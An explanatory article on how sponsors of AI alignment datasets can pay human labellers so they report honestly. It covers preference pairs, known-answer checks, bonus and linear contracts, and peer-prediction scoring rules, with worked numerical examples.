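# Incentive design for honest contributions to shared alignment datasets

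## What contributors supply and why they may not be honest

An alignment dataset is a collection of human judgements that developers use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to behave as people want it to. Most such datasets are used for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Contributors are the people or organisations that supply the judgements. One might pick the better of two answers, another might try to provoke the model into something harmful, and a third might click a thumbs-down icon. Incentive design is the part of economics that deals with setting rewards so that people with their own aims still do what the payer needs. Here the payer is the sponsor (economists would say "principal"), who collects the dataset and sets the rewards. The sponsor needs contributors to look carefully and then report what they concluded. Both are hard to verify because most of the questions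 have no answer key.

### Preference pairs, red-team transcripts and user ratings

The basic item is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two model responses, and a label for the response the contributor prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A developer first trains a model on good example answers, then draws two responses from it for the same prompt and asks a person to pick one. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation, for a ten-year-old, of why the sky is blue. One response is short, friendly and slightly wrong, while the other is correct and full of jargon. Sensible people will disagree about which is better, and the dataset records only which response this contributor chose. Developers accept so little information per item because comparing is easy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*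 (Rawat, 2026) points out that a person cannot give a paragraph a meaningful numerical score but can reliably say which of two is better.

A red-team transcript records a conversation in which the contributor plays the attacker. They might try to extract instructions for a weapon or someone's home address, and they usually note whether the attack worked and how bad the result was. The developer can then turn the transcript into a preference pair by writing a safe reply to the same prompt and marking it as preferred over the harmful one. The transcript can also be used to test later models.

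A user rating gives even less information. Open Assistant, a 2023 volunteer chatbot project, asked people to rate its answers with a thumbs up or down while they chatted. Each rating covers a single response, with no alternative to compare it to, but some training methods can still use it. Rawat mentions KTO, which uses outputs marked desirable or undesirable.

### How the judgements train a model

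To learn from preference pairs, developers assume that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that people choose the higher-scoring response more often the larger the gap. The standard version of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If the two scores are 2 and 1, the first response wins about 73% of the time, and if the scores are equal, it wins half the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 also give about 73%.

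A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. The developer trains it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its original behaviour, because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to its training data.

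Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's score is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a constant. The developer puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model to raise the probability of preferred responses and lower that of rejected ones.

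Under either method, the labels directly shape the model's behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues observe in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) that developers often treat these labels as a gold standard, partly because mistakes are hard to find in a large dataset.

### Contractors, volunteers and voting sites

The leading AI companies hold most human feedback on chatbots and keep it private, according to *The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2025). Paid contractors supply much of it. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

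Pay for this work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, one platform advertised 300 dollars an hour and another 24. The workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

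One such worker, under the pseudonym Katya, describes the job in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, had her install monitoring software before she began. She spent several hours on each task, writing prompts, ideal answers and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her the client's name, and the project stopped two days after she started. On her next project, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. An arrangement like this gives the contractor no stake in how the model turns out.

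OpenAssistant, which began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, relied on volunteers instead. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 people took part and that the resulting dataset contains 161,443 messages (a few thousand of them machine-written) in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers could write a prompt, reply in the role of the assistant, rate a message on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity, or rank several replies to the same message.

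Contributors earned points, which counted towards levels and towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Harder tasks earned more. A large share of the points came later and depended on other users. A reply gained points if others ranked it highly, and lost points if they agreed in voting it down or labelled it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and negative labels.

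The deferred points crudely rewarded each contributor according to what others reported. They favoured replies that pleased other users, so they rewarded quality only if those users judged carefully. Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation by running an automatic toxicity detector over deleted and retained messages. The deleted messages scored higher in all six categories, which is decent evidence that moderators caught abuse, but the test did not measure whether volunteers ranked replies sincerely. A small number of heavy users supplied a large share of the data. In a survey of 270 volunteers, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26.

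OpenAssistant closed in October 2023. According to Willison's (2023) summary in *YouTube: OpenAssistant is Completed*, the founder said the organisers could no longer justify the work of running the servers and the moderation teams.

Anyone can contribute to a public voting site without joining a project. At Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one and then learns which models they were. Each vote is a preference pair, and the site uses the votes to rank models. The visitor gets free answers, but companies care a great deal about the ranking, which gives some people a reason to manipulate it. Community Notes, on the social network X, similarly asks users to rate short corrections attached to posts. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, explains how the Community Notes formula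 favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful.

### What contributors want

Rawat lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labellers among the people a sponsor may encounter. Sorting contributors by what they want helps in choosing rewards.

A paid worker wants money for little effort. The typical dishonest report is uninformative, meaning it does not depend on the item, as when a worker always chooses the first response. Workers can also save effort by copying a colleague or pasting in a language model's answer, and sponsors have dismissed contractors for pasting in model answers. Liu and colleagues describe this worker with a single number η, the probability of treating an item carefully. Otherwise, the worker picks one of the two responses at random. If careful people prefer the first response with probability p, the worker labels it as better with probability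 ηp + (1 − η)/2.

Suppose 90% of careful people prefer the first of two responses, but the workers labelling them are careful only 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random. The first response then gets 74% of the labels. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will still rank the responses correctly, but it will learn a score gap of about 1.05, less than half the true gap of 2.20. This can happen without bad intent, since Liu and colleagues stress that tired or underqualified people produce the same labels.

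Raising pay may not stop contributors from taking shortcuts. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that pay can crowd out people's interest in a task, after which sponsors add more pay and control, and workers look for shortcuts. They rely on a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Children who had been promised a reward chose to draw less once the rewards stopped, and judges rated their drawings slightly lower than those of the other children. This is weak evidence about a lawyer paid by the hour to grade contracts, who probably would not have done the work out of interest anyway. The argument fits volunteer projects better, because their sponsors rely mostly on contributors' interest.

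Some contributors care little about pay and want the model to share their views. Sincerely preferring an unpopular answer is honest, and it is the information the sponsor asked for. Contributors are dishonest when they mark a good answer as bad because of the side it takes, give extreme ratings in place of moderate ones, or vote from several accounts. This does more damage than laziness. Suppose 60% of honest contributors prefer response A to response B on some political prompt. If a fifth of the labels come from people who choose at random, A still gets 58%, but if that fifth comes from people who always choose B, A's share falls to 48% and the reward model learns to score B higher.

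An organisation that joins a shared dataset usually wants the pooled data at little cost to itself. If four companies are building a common set of safety labels, a batch of careful labels might cost one company $10,000 and be worth $4,000 to each of the four, or $16,000 in all. The group gains $6,000, but the company that pays for the batch loses $6,000, so it would do better to let the other three do the labelling. When such an organisation is dishonest, it typically free-rides by contributing little, or by contributing duplicates and leftovers while keeping its best data for itself.

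A contributor can have more than one of these motives. A contractor may also have strong political views, and a company may want both a cheap model and one that favours its products.

### Why the sponsor cannot simply check

Liu and colleagues explain why preference data are hard to check with ordinary quality control. Careful people can agree that a picture shows a cat but disagree about which of two responses is better, so a label that differs from the expert's or the majority's does not by itself show that the contributor was careless. Suppose 60% of careful people would choose the first response in some pair. Two careful contributors will then agree 52% of the time, while two people tossing coins will agree 50% of the time, and a sponsor would need a great many such pairs to tell the two groups apart. On pairs that split people 90 to 10, careful contributors agree 82% of the time, so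 far fewer pairs are needed. Liu and colleagues find that most pairs in the PKU dataset are close to an even split, whereas most in the Skywork dataset are clear. They also cite studies that put the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, but a noise rate alone does not separate carelessness from honest disagreement.

Another check would be to train the model and see whether it improves, but that result arrives late and reflects everyone's work combined. A contributor who supplied 1,000 labels out of a million provided only 0.1% of the data, and developers often add AI-generated data and then measure the model on dozens of scales. Experiments on summarisation and dialogue show that noisier labels produce a worse model overall, which gives the sponsor a reason to care about quality, but they don't provide a way to find out whose labels were at fault.

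### Signals, reports and truthful equilibria

Economists distinguish a contributor's signal, which is their judgment after looking at the item, from their report, which is the answer they submit. The sponsor sees only the reports, so it can base rewards only on them.

Suppose Ana and Ben label the same preference pair without talking, and the sponsor pays each of them one dollar if their labels match. Over many pairs, each of them prefers the first response half the time, and whichever response Ana prefers, there is an 80% chance that Ben prefers it too. If Ben reports his preference honestly, Ana expects 80 cents from reporting hers honestly and 20 cents from reporting the opposite. The same holds for Ben, so honest reporting is each contributor's best choice if the other is honest. This is called a truthful equilibrium.

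It is also an equilibrium for both contributors to always report "first response", since their reports match every time and each earns the full dollar without reading anything. The *Aggregation* chapter describes this problem in older schemes, where contributors could earn more by coordinating on uninformative answers than by telling the truth.

So far we have ignored the time Ana spends looking. Suppose that time is worth 25 cents to her. If Ben is honest, she nets 55 cents by looking and reporting honestly and 50 cents by guessing blindly, so she looks. If her time is worth 40 cents instead, looking nets her only 40 cents, so she guesses.

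A reward rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is in each contributor's own interest. In the weaker sense, this only has to hold when the others are honest, and the one-dollar rule meets this condition as long as looking costs less than 30 cents. A rule is strategyproof, which is stricter, if no contributor can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. The one-dollar rule is not strategyproof, because if Ben always reports "first response", Ana earns the most by doing the same.

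## Checking work and paying a bonus for it

A sponsor can check some of each contributor's work directly and pay according to the result, instead of comparing Ana with Ben. The sponsor only needs checks that attentive people pass more often than inattentive ones, not a right answer for every pair.

### The effort model

Liu and colleagues analyse such checks by letting the contributor choose η, the probability of judging an item carefully instead of flipping a coin. The contributor first learns how the pay works, then chooses η by weighing the expected pay against the effort. Each equal increase in η takes at least as much additional effort as the one before.

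Suppose every check ends in a pass or a fail, and a coin flip passes half the time. The chance of passing is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where c measures how informative the check is. If c is 0.8, a fully careful contributor passes 90% of the checks, someone who is careful half the time passes 70%, and a guesser passes 50%. To estimate η to a given accuracy, the sponsor needs a number of checks roughly proportional to 1/c², so halving c means checking four times as many items.

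### Expert review, repeated items and known-answer questions

In expert review, the sponsor picks some of a contributor's finished labels at random, has an expert label the same pairs, and counts how often the two agree. For a single pair, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the share of careful people who prefer the first response and q is the chance that the expert does. Expert review therefore does poorly when tastes differ. If p and q are both 0.9, c is 0.64, but if they are both 0.6, c is 0.04. If the expert leans the opposite way from most careful people, c is negative, and being careful lowers the contributor's score.

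Liu and colleagues calculated how many items the best possible review would need, assuming the reviewer knew exactly how the population splits on every pair. On three of the four preference datasets, the review needed 100 to 500 items per contributor to bring the error rate down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, has clearer pairs and needed far fewer. If a contributor labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert reviewer would be redoing so much of the work that the sponsor might as well hire the expert to do the labelling, and someone would also have to check the expert's work.

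Repeating items avoids the problem of differing tastes, because it compares each contributor's answers with their own earlier ones. The sponsor slips some pairs into the batch a second time and counts how often the contributor gives the same answer. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. The value of c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful contributor changes their answer. If careful people repeat themselves 95% of the time, c is 0.9, no matter how evenly the population splits. In the calculations, repeated items beat even the best possible expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the closely split PKU pairs.

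That result depends on careless people choosing at random, but a contributor who always picks the longer response is careless and perfectly consistent. The model also uses the same δ for every pair, although people probably change their minds more often when the two responses are close. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values for δ rather than measuring it on real contributors.

Known-answer questions, or golden questions, are items whose correct label the sponsor already knows. If careful people get 99% of them right, c is 0.98.

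The table gives a rough calculation of how many items a sponsor needs in order to distinguish a fully careful contributor from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. For expert review, it assumes that the expert's tastes match the population's.

| Check | Fully careful contributor passes | 80% careful contributor passes | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, pairs that split people 60 to 40 | 52% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
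| Expert review, pairs that split people 90 to 10 | 82% | 75.6% | about 440 |
| Repeated items, if careful people repeat themselves 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Known-answer questions, if careful people get 99% right | 99% | 89.2% | about 60 |

Catching someone who guesses on everything takes far fewer items, except on the 60 to 40 pairs, where it still takes thousands.

### Choosing the known-answer questions

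Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), largely the same group of researchers, studied how to choose these questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred of them. The answers should be close to certain, or the sponsor will mistake sincere disagreement for carelessness. The questions should also look like the rest of the batch, so that contributors treat them the same way.

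To find such questions cheaply, the researchers score every pair with a reward model and keep those where it is most confident about the winner. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets the researchers tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

Both criteria are hard to satisfy at once. A pair with an obvious winner takes less thought than a typical pair, so a contributor who skims everything may still get it right. A good score is evidence that someone read the responses, but weaker evidence about how they judge pairs that are close in quality.

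The group then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses to harmful or sensitive prompts and chose the safer response in each pair. They earned £1, plus a 50p bonus if they got both check questions right. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary pairs on which the reward model was more than 99.99% confident. For the other 45, the researchers used the same two pairs but added a sentence to explain that this was an attention check and which response to select. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could use them to measure accuracy.

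With the ordinary-looking checks, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. With the labelled checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. As expected, the ordinary-looking checks separated good contributors from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. But with 45 people in each group and seven scored pairs per person, the difference could easily be chance. Everyone was offered the bonus, so the experiment also can't show whether it made people more careful.

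### A bonus for passing, or pay for each right answer

Under a bonus contract, contributors who pass a test get a fixed amount on top of their base pay. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks they pass.

Suppose a batch of 200 pairs contains 20 known-answer questions, and the sponsor pays a $100 bonus to anyone who gets at least 15 of them right. A contributor gets 90% right when careful and 50% when guessing. Careful labelling costs them $60 worth of effort for the whole batch, and proportionally less for part of it.

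| Share of pairs done carefully | Accuracy | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 0.989 | $39 |
| Seven in eight | 85% | 0.933 | $41 |
| Three in four | 80% | 0.804 | $35 |
| Half | 70% | 0.42 | $12 |
| None | 50% | 0.021 | $2 |

Working half-carefully saves $30 of effort but lowers the chance of the bonus from 0.989 to 0.42, which costs $57 on average. Skimming only one pair in eight does pay, however, because it saves $7.50 of effort and costs $5.60 in expected bonus.

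The sponsor could raise the pass mark to 17. Taking full care would then be the best choice, netting the contributor $27, compared with $12 for taking care on seven pairs in eight. But a fully careful contributor would miss the bonus 13% of the time through bad luck.

Liu and colleagues assume that contributors are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain payment to a gamble with the same average, so the sponsor also has to pay more on average when luck affects pay. In the ideal case, the sponsor observes η perfectly and pays for exactly the amount of care it wants, with no gamble. With n checks, the sponsor's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear contract. No contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

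The bonus does worse because contributors respond to it. A longer test is more predictable, so contributors can ease off until they are only just above the pass mark, and some of them keep failing. If their care stayed fixed at a level above the mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially as the sponsor added questions. Under a linear contract, there is no mark to aim for, and pay depends on an average of n results, whose variance falls as 1/n.

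For large n, increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a bonus. These rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is cheaper with 20 questions.

In the example, full care adds eight right answers on average and costs $60, so a linear contract has to pay more than $7.50 per right answer. At $8, the standard deviation of a careful contributor's pay is about $11, compared with $34 for the $100 bonus with a pass mark of 17. However, a guesser would collect $80 on average, which the sponsor would have to recover by lowering the base pay. A contributor who did only half the batch carefully would also be just $2 worse off than one who did it all carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues make the related objection that a linear contract, unlike a pass mark, doesn't guarantee the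 sponsor rough control over the quality contributors aim for.

If contributors cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with a single check. The difference in pay between passing every check and failing every check would have to be twice the cost of full care divided by c. That is $150 in the example, but it would be $3,000 if the sponsor relied on a check as weak as expert review of pairs that split people 60 to 40, and few contributors would accept stakes that high.

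### When skill is the limit

A bonus can only improve the data if contributors could do better by trying harder. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind. They asked people on Prolific to research whether a chatbot's sentences were factually accurate, and scored their answers against labels from specially trained raters. Some participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right.

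On the 280 sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest, people were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% of the time with it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Among people who could see search results and quotations that the AI had found, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it.

The people offered a bonus seem to have spent longer on each sentence, which suggests they did try harder. The one sign that it helped was that accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong. But this only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons.

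The pass mark may have been part of the problem. A rater who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings, but only about a 6% chance over 36 ratings. Such a rater has little reason to try harder on a long session, and would do best to stop after six. (The participants also rated some easier sentences, so their real chances were probably better than this.)

Other changes helped more. Showing people the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, a significant improvement. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the task without any AI help, people from the same pool scored 74.1% on the same sentences. The researchers attributed the higher score to practice, although some weaker raters may have dropped out.

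On the 20-question test, an expert who is careful half the time and a novice who always tries hard but is right only 70% of the time both pass with probability 0.42. The sponsor can't tell them apart from their scores. A larger bonus might persuade the expert to work harder, but the novice needs training, better information or easier items.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) offers weak evidence for favouring feedback over bonuses. This IBM study followed two groups for about a year as they wrote conversations for testing chatbots that look up documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). One group were hourly staff who could question the researchers directly. The other group were contractors who were paid for each accepted conversation and got feedback through an intermediary.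 In the samples the researchers analysed, reviewers kept 110 of 127 conversations from the staff (87%) and 173 of 251 from the contractors (69%). The staff generally had more years of annotation experience, so the difference may have little to do with pay or feedback.

### Checking unpaid users

Sponsors have less control over people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which one they prefer. The user knows what they wanted, so they may be the best judge, but they have no particular reason to read both responses. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that known-answer questions and repeated items don't suit this setting, because users write their own prompts and the company can't make them answer the same one twice.

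Their solution is to generate the two responses with two models of known unequal quality. If fully attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose μ is 0.74 and each user makes 50 comparisons. A user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will pick the stronger model about 37 times, while one with an attentiveness of 0.2 will pick it about 27 times. The company can see this difference without reading any of the prompts or responses.

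Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with expectation-maximisation, a standard method. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each user's attentiveness from their votes, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The company then discards the votes of the least attentive users. The company needs a rough idea of μ beforehand, because a fully attentive user when μ is 0.6 behaves like a 20% attentive user when μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few tens of prompts.

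Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated users. Most of the experiments had 400 users with 50 comparisons each, and a reward model stood in for an attentive person. In one test, a fifth of the users were mostly casual. A language model trained on everyone's votes beat its original version 63% of the time, and this rose to 67% after they removed the fifth of users who seemed least attentive. In three other tests, filtering improved the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points.

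The method needs a difference in quality between the two models. When the same model wrote both responses, filtering had no effect on the win rate. A very large difference makes users easier to classify, but the losing responses may be too poor for training. Cai and Li got their best overall results with μ at 0.74, although the win rate after filtering was 64% at both 0.74 and 0.98.

Real users would be harder to classify. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and so would someone whose questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kinds of prompts they write, which would help with the easy questions but not with the preference for shorter answers. They also propose rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. That would give users a reason to guess which response came from the stronger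 model, perhaps from its length or formatting, and vote for it even when they preferred the other.

### When contributors recognise the checks

All these results assume that contributors treat the checked items like any others. If contributors can recognise the checks, they can label those carefully and guess on the rest. In the earlier example, being careful on only the 20 known-answer questions among the 200 pairs costs $6 of effort instead of $60 and leaves the chance of the bonus at 0.989, so the contributor nets $93 instead of $39. The sponsor sees an excellent score even though the other 180 labels are worthless guesses.

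Contributors can recognise a check by its wording, as with the labelled attention checks on Prolific. They can also find checks by comparing their batches. Suppose every contributor gets the same 20 known-answer questions, mixed in with 180 ordinary pairs chosen at random from a pool of 20,000. Two contributors who compare batches will find about 22 pairs in common, and 20 of them will be checks. Asking more known-answer questions makes the test more accurate but doesn't prevent this if everyone gets the same ones. The sponsor would need a large supply of questions, a different selection for each contributor, and regular replacements.

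Repeated items are harder to leak, because the sponsor can repeat different pairs for different people. But a contributor could use a simple script to record their answers and find repeated pairs. They could then guess the first time, give the same answer the second time, and pass every check without reading anything. Reversing the order of the two responses would not help if the script matched the text.

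Expert review needs many items, but the sponsor can choose which labels to review after the contributor has submitted them, so the contributor has no planted questions to recognise. Peer prediction, which scores contributors against each other, also needs no planted questions.

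## Scoring contributors against each other when there is no right answer

Peer prediction pays each contributor based on how their reports relate statistically to other contributors' reports, so several people have to label the same items.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest method is to pay two contributors when their reports match, as in the one-dollar rule for Ana and Ben. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces the idea to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same description. The rule is easy to explain, and it suited Ana and Ben because each preferred the first response half the time. It fails when one answer is much more common than the other.

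Suppose Ana and Ben now label chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. In truth, 10% of the responses are unsafe, and each of them independently judges a response correctly 80% of the time. Ana will judge 26% of the responses unsafe: 8% that really are, and 18% that she gets wrong. When she judges a response unsafe, the chance that Ben does too is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2}{0.26} = \frac{0.10}{0.26} \approx 38\%$$

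If Ben is honest, Ana therefore expects 38 cents from saying "unsafe" and 62 cents from saying "safe". Ben faces the same choice, so they both call everything safe. Their answers match every time, and the sponsor never learns about the unsafe responses.

If contributors are equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, paying for agreement supports honesty only when they are right more often than someone who calls everything safe. Here 90% of responses are safe, so contributors must be more than 90% accurate. If only 1% of responses were unsafe, they would need to be more than 99% accurate. The rule is therefore least useful for rare problems, which are often the ones a sponsor most wants to find.

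Rewarding agreement also discourages contributors from using their expertise. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A doctor who spots a dosing error that most reviewers would miss has the same reason to keep quiet.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) solved this problem by treating each report as a forecast of someone else's report. The method uses a proper scoring rule, a formula for paying forecasters once the outcome is known. Forecasters expect to earn the most under such a rule by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less on average.

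One strictly proper rule, the quadratic rule, pays a dollar minus the square of the forecast's error. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain. If she says 30%, she loses 49 cents when it rains and 9 cents when it stays dry, so she earns 79 cents on average. If she says 0%, she loses the dollar when it rains and earns only 70 cents on average. The logarithmic rule, also common, pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

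The mechanism has four steps:

1. For each possible report, the sponsor works out how likely another contributor is to say "unsafe". In the example, this is 38% if Ana judged the response unsafe and 22% if she judged it safe.
2. Ana submits her label and nothing else.
3. The sponsor picks another contributor who labelled the same response, such as Ben.
4. The sponsor converts Ana's label into the matching forecast and pays her according to how well it predicted Ben's label.

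With the quadratic rule, the payments are:

| Ana's report | Forecast that Ben says "unsafe" | Pay if Ben says "unsafe" | Pay if Ben says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 38% | $0.62 | $0.85 |
| "Safe" | 22% | $0.39 | $0.95 |

If Ben is honest and Ana judges a response unsafe, she expects 76.3 cents for saying "unsafe" and 73.5 cents for saying "safe". If she judges it safe, she expects 83.1 cents for saying "safe" and 80.2 cents for saying "unsafe". Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, even though Ana still expects Ben to disagree with her whenever she says "unsafe".

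The differences are small, and the reward for looking is even smaller. Ana averages only 0.7 cents more per item if she looks and reports honestly than if she says "safe" without reading anything. Miller and colleagues point out that the sponsor can multiply all the payments by a constant to cover the cost of effort, and add or subtract a fixed amount, without changing the incentive to be honest. If looking costs Ana 25 cents, the sponsor has to multiply the payments by about 34, which would put the highest and lowest payments for a single label about $19 apart.

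The sponsor must also know in advance how common unsafe responses are and how often contributors judge each kind correctly, and the contributors must share those beliefs. Suppose the sponsor assumes that 10% of responses are unsafe, but the true figure is 4% and contributors know it. Someone who judges a response unsafe then expects Ben to agree only 29% of the time. That is closer to the 22% forecast for a "safe" report than to the 38% forecast for an "unsafe" one, so saying "safe" pays better.

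Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), object that this is circular. If people rated honestly before there were any incentives, the sponsor doesn't need the mechanism, and if they didn't, the sponsor can't get the right probabilities from their ratings. A sponsor could use a sample of expert labels instead, but would then have to pay for some expert review.

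Witkowski and Parkes propose asking each contributor to forecast another contributor's answer before and after seeing the item. If Ana puts the chance of Ben saying "unsafe" at 26% before reading and 38% after, the sponsor can infer that she judged the response unsafe. Contributors can hold different beliefs, and the sponsor doesn't need to know them. However, this version only works for questions with two possible answers, and Ana has to estimate two probabilities for every item.

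### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each contributor for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The contributors still need to share the same background beliefs, but the sponsor doesn't need to know them. A contributor who gives answer k scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

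Here x̄ⱼ is the share of contributors who gave answer j, yⱼ is this contributor's prediction of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The sponsor chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts.

The second part of the formula rewards accurate predictions, since it is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do. If Ana judges a response unsafe, she predicts that 38% of the crowd will say so, but she knows that people who judged it safe will predict only 22%, so she expects "unsafe" to be more common than the average prediction.

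When the crowd is large and honest and Ana judges a response unsafe, she earns 0.13 on average for saying "unsafe" and −0.31 for saying "safe". When she judges it safe, she earns 0.04 on average for saying "safe" and −0.17 for saying "unsafe".

The method needs many labels for every item because it compares predictions with the actual shares of answers. Collecting that many is expensive, and developers often collect only a few. Witkowski and Parkes also developed a version that works with three or more people if there are only two possible answers. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that contributors can earn the maximum under that version by all giving the same answer every time.

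Asking for predictions also adds work. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, doubt that sponsors will adopt such methods, because people reason badly about probabilities and interfaces for reporting them are awkward to build.

### Subtracting agreement across different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh avoid the second question by using each contributor's labels on many items. The sponsor gives Ana a point if her label matches Ben's on a response they both labelled. It then compares Ana's label for a second response with Ben's label for a third, and deducts a point if those match. Labels for unrelated responses can only match through general habits, such as saying "safe" most of the time, so the deduction cancels the points that those habits earn.

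Over a batch, each of Ana's labels counts in both kinds of comparison. An "unsafe" label is therefore worth the chance that Ben says "unsafe" about the same response, minus the chance that he says it about an unrelated one:

| Ana's judgement | She says "unsafe" | She says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.385 − 0.26 = +0.125 | 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125 |
| Safe | 0.216 − 0.26 = −0.044 | 0.784 − 0.74 = +0.044 |

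Honesty is the better strategy in both rows, and an honest contributor averages 0.065 per item. If everyone always says "safe", they match on every shared item and on every unrelated pair, so they all score 0. Random guessing also scores 0 on average.

To reduce the role of luck, the sponsor can average over all the possible comparisons. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give the formula for N shared items, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two contributors' labels for item i:

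$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of items with } a_i = b_i}{N} - \frac{\text{number of ordered pairs } i \neq j \text{ with } a_i = b_j}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben share five items. Ana flags the first and fourth as unsafe, and Ben flags only the first. They agree on four of the five items, and their labels match in 10 of the 20 cross-item pairs, so each scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If Ana had called everything safe, she would still have agreed with Ben on four items, but her labels would also have matched his in 16 of the 20 cross-item pairs, so her score would have been 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

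If looking costs 25 cents, the sponsor has to pay about $4 per point for each item. That is more manageable than the forecasting method's $19 range, but luck still affects pay. At this rate, an honest contributor who shares 100 items with a peer earns $26 on average, with a standard deviation of about $17. Paying each contributor for their average score against several peers would reduce the variation.

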